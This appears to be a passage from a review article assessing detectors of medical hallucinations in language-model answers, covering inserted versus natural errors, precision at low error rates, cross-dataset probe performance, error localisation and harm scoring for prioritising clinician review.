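The best comparisons of inserted and naturally occurring errors come from outside medicine. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into general-knowledge texts and records of AI agents carrying out tasks, then tested 14 models on both these errors and naturally occurring ones. The models' accuracies on the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.95 for English texts but only 0.17 for agent records. A high correlation means that models that do better on one kind of error tend to do better on the other, but their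 scores on the two kinds can still differ. If every model scored 20 points lower on natural errors, the correlation would be the same.

*HalluPeer* (2026) tests detectors on reviews of scientific papers. Annotators found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 real reviews, and a detector based on Qwen3-32B, trained only on artificial errors, caught all 20. With so few cases, the detector's true recall could be as low as about 83%. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews.

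In *HalluGen* (2025), a detector for restored images did less well on real errors than on artificial ones. Its AUROC was 0.91 for artificial errors that contradicted the original measurements, 0.77 for artificial errors that fitted the measurements, and 0.73 for the output of real restoration systems. Detectors for medical text need the same kind of test, using clinician-labelled errors that models made without being deliberately induced to make them.

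### Precision when hallucinations are rare

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are hallucinated, its precision is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to 1,000 answers.

| Hallucinated answers | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Hallucinated share of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
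| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A developer who tested it on a balanced benchmark could truthfully report that nine in ten alarms were correct, but in a hospital where 5% of answers were hallucinated, seven in ten alarms would be false.

A false-alarm rate of 10% may also be optimistic. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of four small models answering medical questions. At 80% recall, precision was 47% for Llama-3.1-8B and 75% for Meditron-7B. The paper reports that the detector performed best on Meditron and another medical model, PMC-LLaMA-7B, but this is mainly because those models were wrong more often. Meditron hallucinated in 56% of its answers, compared with 21% for Llama.

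These figures imply that the probe wrongly flagged about 24% of Llama's non-hallucinated answers and 34% of Meditron's, so it was actually better on Llama. If only 5% of answers were hallucinated, precision would fall to about 15% for Llama and 11% for Meditron.

The peer-review detector shows the same effect on real data. Fewer than 2% of the reviews contained hallucinations, so the detector raised about 252 false alarms and only 20 correct ones, a precision of 7%.

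### New datasets and new models

Vankadaru and colleagues also trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on others. They used MedMCQA, MedQA and two parts of PubMedQA, one labelled by experts and one generated automatically. The table gives AUROCs. The last two columns are averages of the published results, and the "dataset alone" column is calculated from the hallucination rates.

| Model | All datasets together | Dataset alone | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
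|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.667 | 0.863 | 0.688 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.601 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.746 | 0.567 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.671 | 0.504 |

On a dataset they weren't trained on, the probes' scores fell by 0.17 to 0.20, and the probe for PMC-LLaMA did no better than chance. A hospital's questions would also differ from the training data, so these lower scores are a better guide to how well the probes would work there.

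The headline figures are inflated because they pool all four datasets, whose error rates differ. Meditron, for example, was wrong on 74% of the MedQA questions but only 5% of the automatically generated PubMedQA ones. A detector that used only the source of each question would have an AUROC of 0.770 for Meditron (the "dataset alone" column), and the real probe's 0.796 is hardly better. Llama's probe clearly detects something more, since it scores 0.863 against 0.667 for the dataset alone.

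Studies of other detectors disagree about whether they work on unfamiliar data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several general-purpose methods that use a model's internal states, and none beat chance on such data. But *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a medical classifier on text about clinical trials, which it was trained on, and 0.96 on paragraphs about diseases. The disease paragraphs were synthetic, and about 35% of them contained hallucinations. The result is good evidence that the classifier works on a new medical topic, but weaker evidence that it can detect spontaneous errors.

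Extra training can improve detection on some texts and worsen it on others. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on sets of 5,000 of their own examples, half of them hallucinated. The models improved on matching test questions and on Chinese texts from another benchmark, but got worse on outside English texts and agent records.

Changing the model that writes the errors seems to matter less. When *HalluPeer* used Mistral and Llama models instead of Qwen to insert the errors, the detectors' scores usually moved by less than 0.05. However, all the models were given the same error categories and instructions, so the form of the errors stayed the same.

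Detectors can also fail when only the question changes. For example, uncertainty measures failed when Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option in questions about medical images.

### Finding the false passage

A doctor who receives a page of advice marked "possibly hallucinated" still has to find the mistake. Some detectors are described as explainable because they break an answer into small pieces and score each one. Chen and colleagues tested whether the piece these detectors score as most suspect contains the error.

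A language model inserted one error, such as a substituted name or an invented survival time, into each of a set of true statements based on PubMedQA. This produced 295 usable statements with the exact location of the error known. Larger pieces of a statement are more likely to contain the error by chance, so each detector was compared with a random choice among its own pieces.

| Detector | Size of piece | Detector's choice contains the error | Random choice contains the error |
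|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the source text | Clause | 62.0% | 41.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% |
| FAVA | Phrase | 55.3% | about 18.8% |
| AdaTriple | Triple | 39.3% | 36.0% |

AdaTriple converts text into triples, such as "bipolar, causes, diagnostic instability", and checks them against a medical database and the evidence. It was the only method that didn't clearly beat chance. Chen and colleagues developed AdaTriple themselves, which makes their negative result more credible. FAVA, a model trained to mark false phrases, beat chance by the widest margin, but it found only a third of the invented details, compared with 57–67% of the other types of error.

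The scoring was generous, because a piece counted as containing the error if it shared even one significant word with it. The errors were also easier to isolate than the reversed conclusions in the MedHallu answers. These results therefore probably overstate how well the detectors would help a doctor find a mistake that a model made spontaneously.

AdaTriple failed partly because the triples included the error in only 59.3% of statements, which is the explanation Chen and colleagues give. It was also poor at identifying the wrong triple. When a triple did include the error, AdaTriple ranked it first 66% of the time, while a random choice would have been right 61% of the time.

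The published conclusion that detecting a hallucination and locating it are separate abilities is based on AdaTriple, which had the second-best detection score of five methods (an average F1 of 0.609) but failed to locate errors. However, if half the answers were hallucinated, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.667. AdaTriple was probably a weak detector among other weak ones, so its failure to locate errors doesn't show that a good detector would fail too.

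Qiu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with newer models. On English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 84.9% accurate at judging whether a text contained an error, but its F1 for locating the errors was only 0.73. GPT-5.4 scored 71.3% and 0.43, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.8% and 0.24.

The gap between accuracy and location scores is smaller than it looks in these figures. An "uncertain" verdict earned half a mark, so a model that always answered "uncertain" would score 50% for accuracy and 0 for location. If accuracy is rescaled so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, Gemini scores 0.70 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.43, almost the same as their location scores. The low location scores are still a practical problem, because a doctor who checked only the passages GPT-5.4 marked would miss many errors and waste time on correct text.

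### Scoring the possible harm

Detection scores, like ordinary hallucination rates, usually ignore how serious each error is. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes scoring replies by the harm they could do if a patient acted on them. The score looks for words and phrases in six categories: treatment instructions, warnings against a treatment, doses, urgency, high-risk drugs and overconfident claims. Its formula is

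score = Σ(*w* × *n*) / (1 + log(1 + *L*)),

where *n* is 1 if a phrase appears in the reply and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is a weight that Doshi chose for its severity, and *L* is the length of the reply in tokens. If the phrases in a 99-token reply had a total weight of 5, the score would be 5 / (1 + ln 100), or about 0.89, using natural logarithms. The same phrases in a nine-token reply would score 1.51.

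Doshi's score relies on matching patterns in the text, but whether a sentence is dangerous depends on its meaning. A search for "stop" and "insulin" would match both "stop your insulin" and "never stop your insulin without asking your doctor". The sentence "pressure in the chest is usually a strained muscle, and a warm bath often helps" contains no obvious trigger phrase, but it could delay treatment for a heart attack. Doshi acknowledges that the patterns can miss subtle unsafe advice and overstate the risk in harmless text, and presents the score as a way to compare models, not to detect hallucinations.

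A follow-up study, *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026), replaces the phrase search with three judge models that rate severity from 0 to 5. The judges rated six small models' replies to 200 real patient questions. They can take account of meaning, but they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on severity was 0.71 for doses, 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-risk drugs. The paper does not yet compare their ratings with clinicians' ratings.

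Neither version checks whether the advice is right. The judges' instructions assign the highest severity to a dose of insulin, even a correct one, because insulin is dangerous if misused. A hospital could use such a score to decide which answers to check first, but a high score alone does not justify rejecting one.

Doshi also reports almost no correlation between the risk scores and hallucination (−0.065 across 300 replies) and concludes that harm and factual accuracy are independent. But the study measured hallucination as the share of essential facts that a reply failed to support, so an entirely true reply that left out half of those facts would have a hallucination rate of 50%. The result shows that risky language was nearly unrelated to missing information, but leaves open whether it is related to false statements.

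### Ranking answers for human review

An imperfect detector can still be useful for choosing which answers people check first. If 50 of 1,000 answers were hallucinations, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 135 answers, including 40 of the hallucinations. A reviewer who read those 135 answers would find about six times as many hallucinations as one who read 135 at random, who would find about seven. This holds even though 70% of the detector's alarms would be false.

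Detection still helps the reviewer when the false-alarm rate is higher. At the 24% rate estimated for Llama's probe, the reviewer would read about 264 answers to find the same 40 hallucinations, while 264 answers chosen at random would contain about 13. In the peer-review test, people could have found all 20 genuine hallucinations by reading fewer than a quarter of the reviews.

Ranking also avoids the need for a fixed cut-off, because reviewers can start with the most suspect answer and stop when they run out of time. They can also check answers labelled "uncertain". On English passages about invented people and things, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled about 7% as hallucinated and the rest as uncertain, so reviewers would have seen every passage only if the uncertain ones were sent to them too.

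This defence works only if reviewers take the alarms seriously and can recognise errors, and neither is guaranteed. In research that Doshi cites, clinicians overrode more than 90% of computer warnings about drug interactions, and they could also ignore a detector whose alarms are mostly false. Reviewers may also trust unflagged answers too much, including wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence, which uncertainty-based detectors rank as safest.

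A hospital could estimate how many hallucinations a detector misses by having clinicians check a random sample of unflagged answers as well as the flagged ones. If 5% of answers were hallucinated, clinicians would have to label about 1,000 answers to find 50 hallucinations. If the detector caught 40 of those 50, its true recall could still plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.
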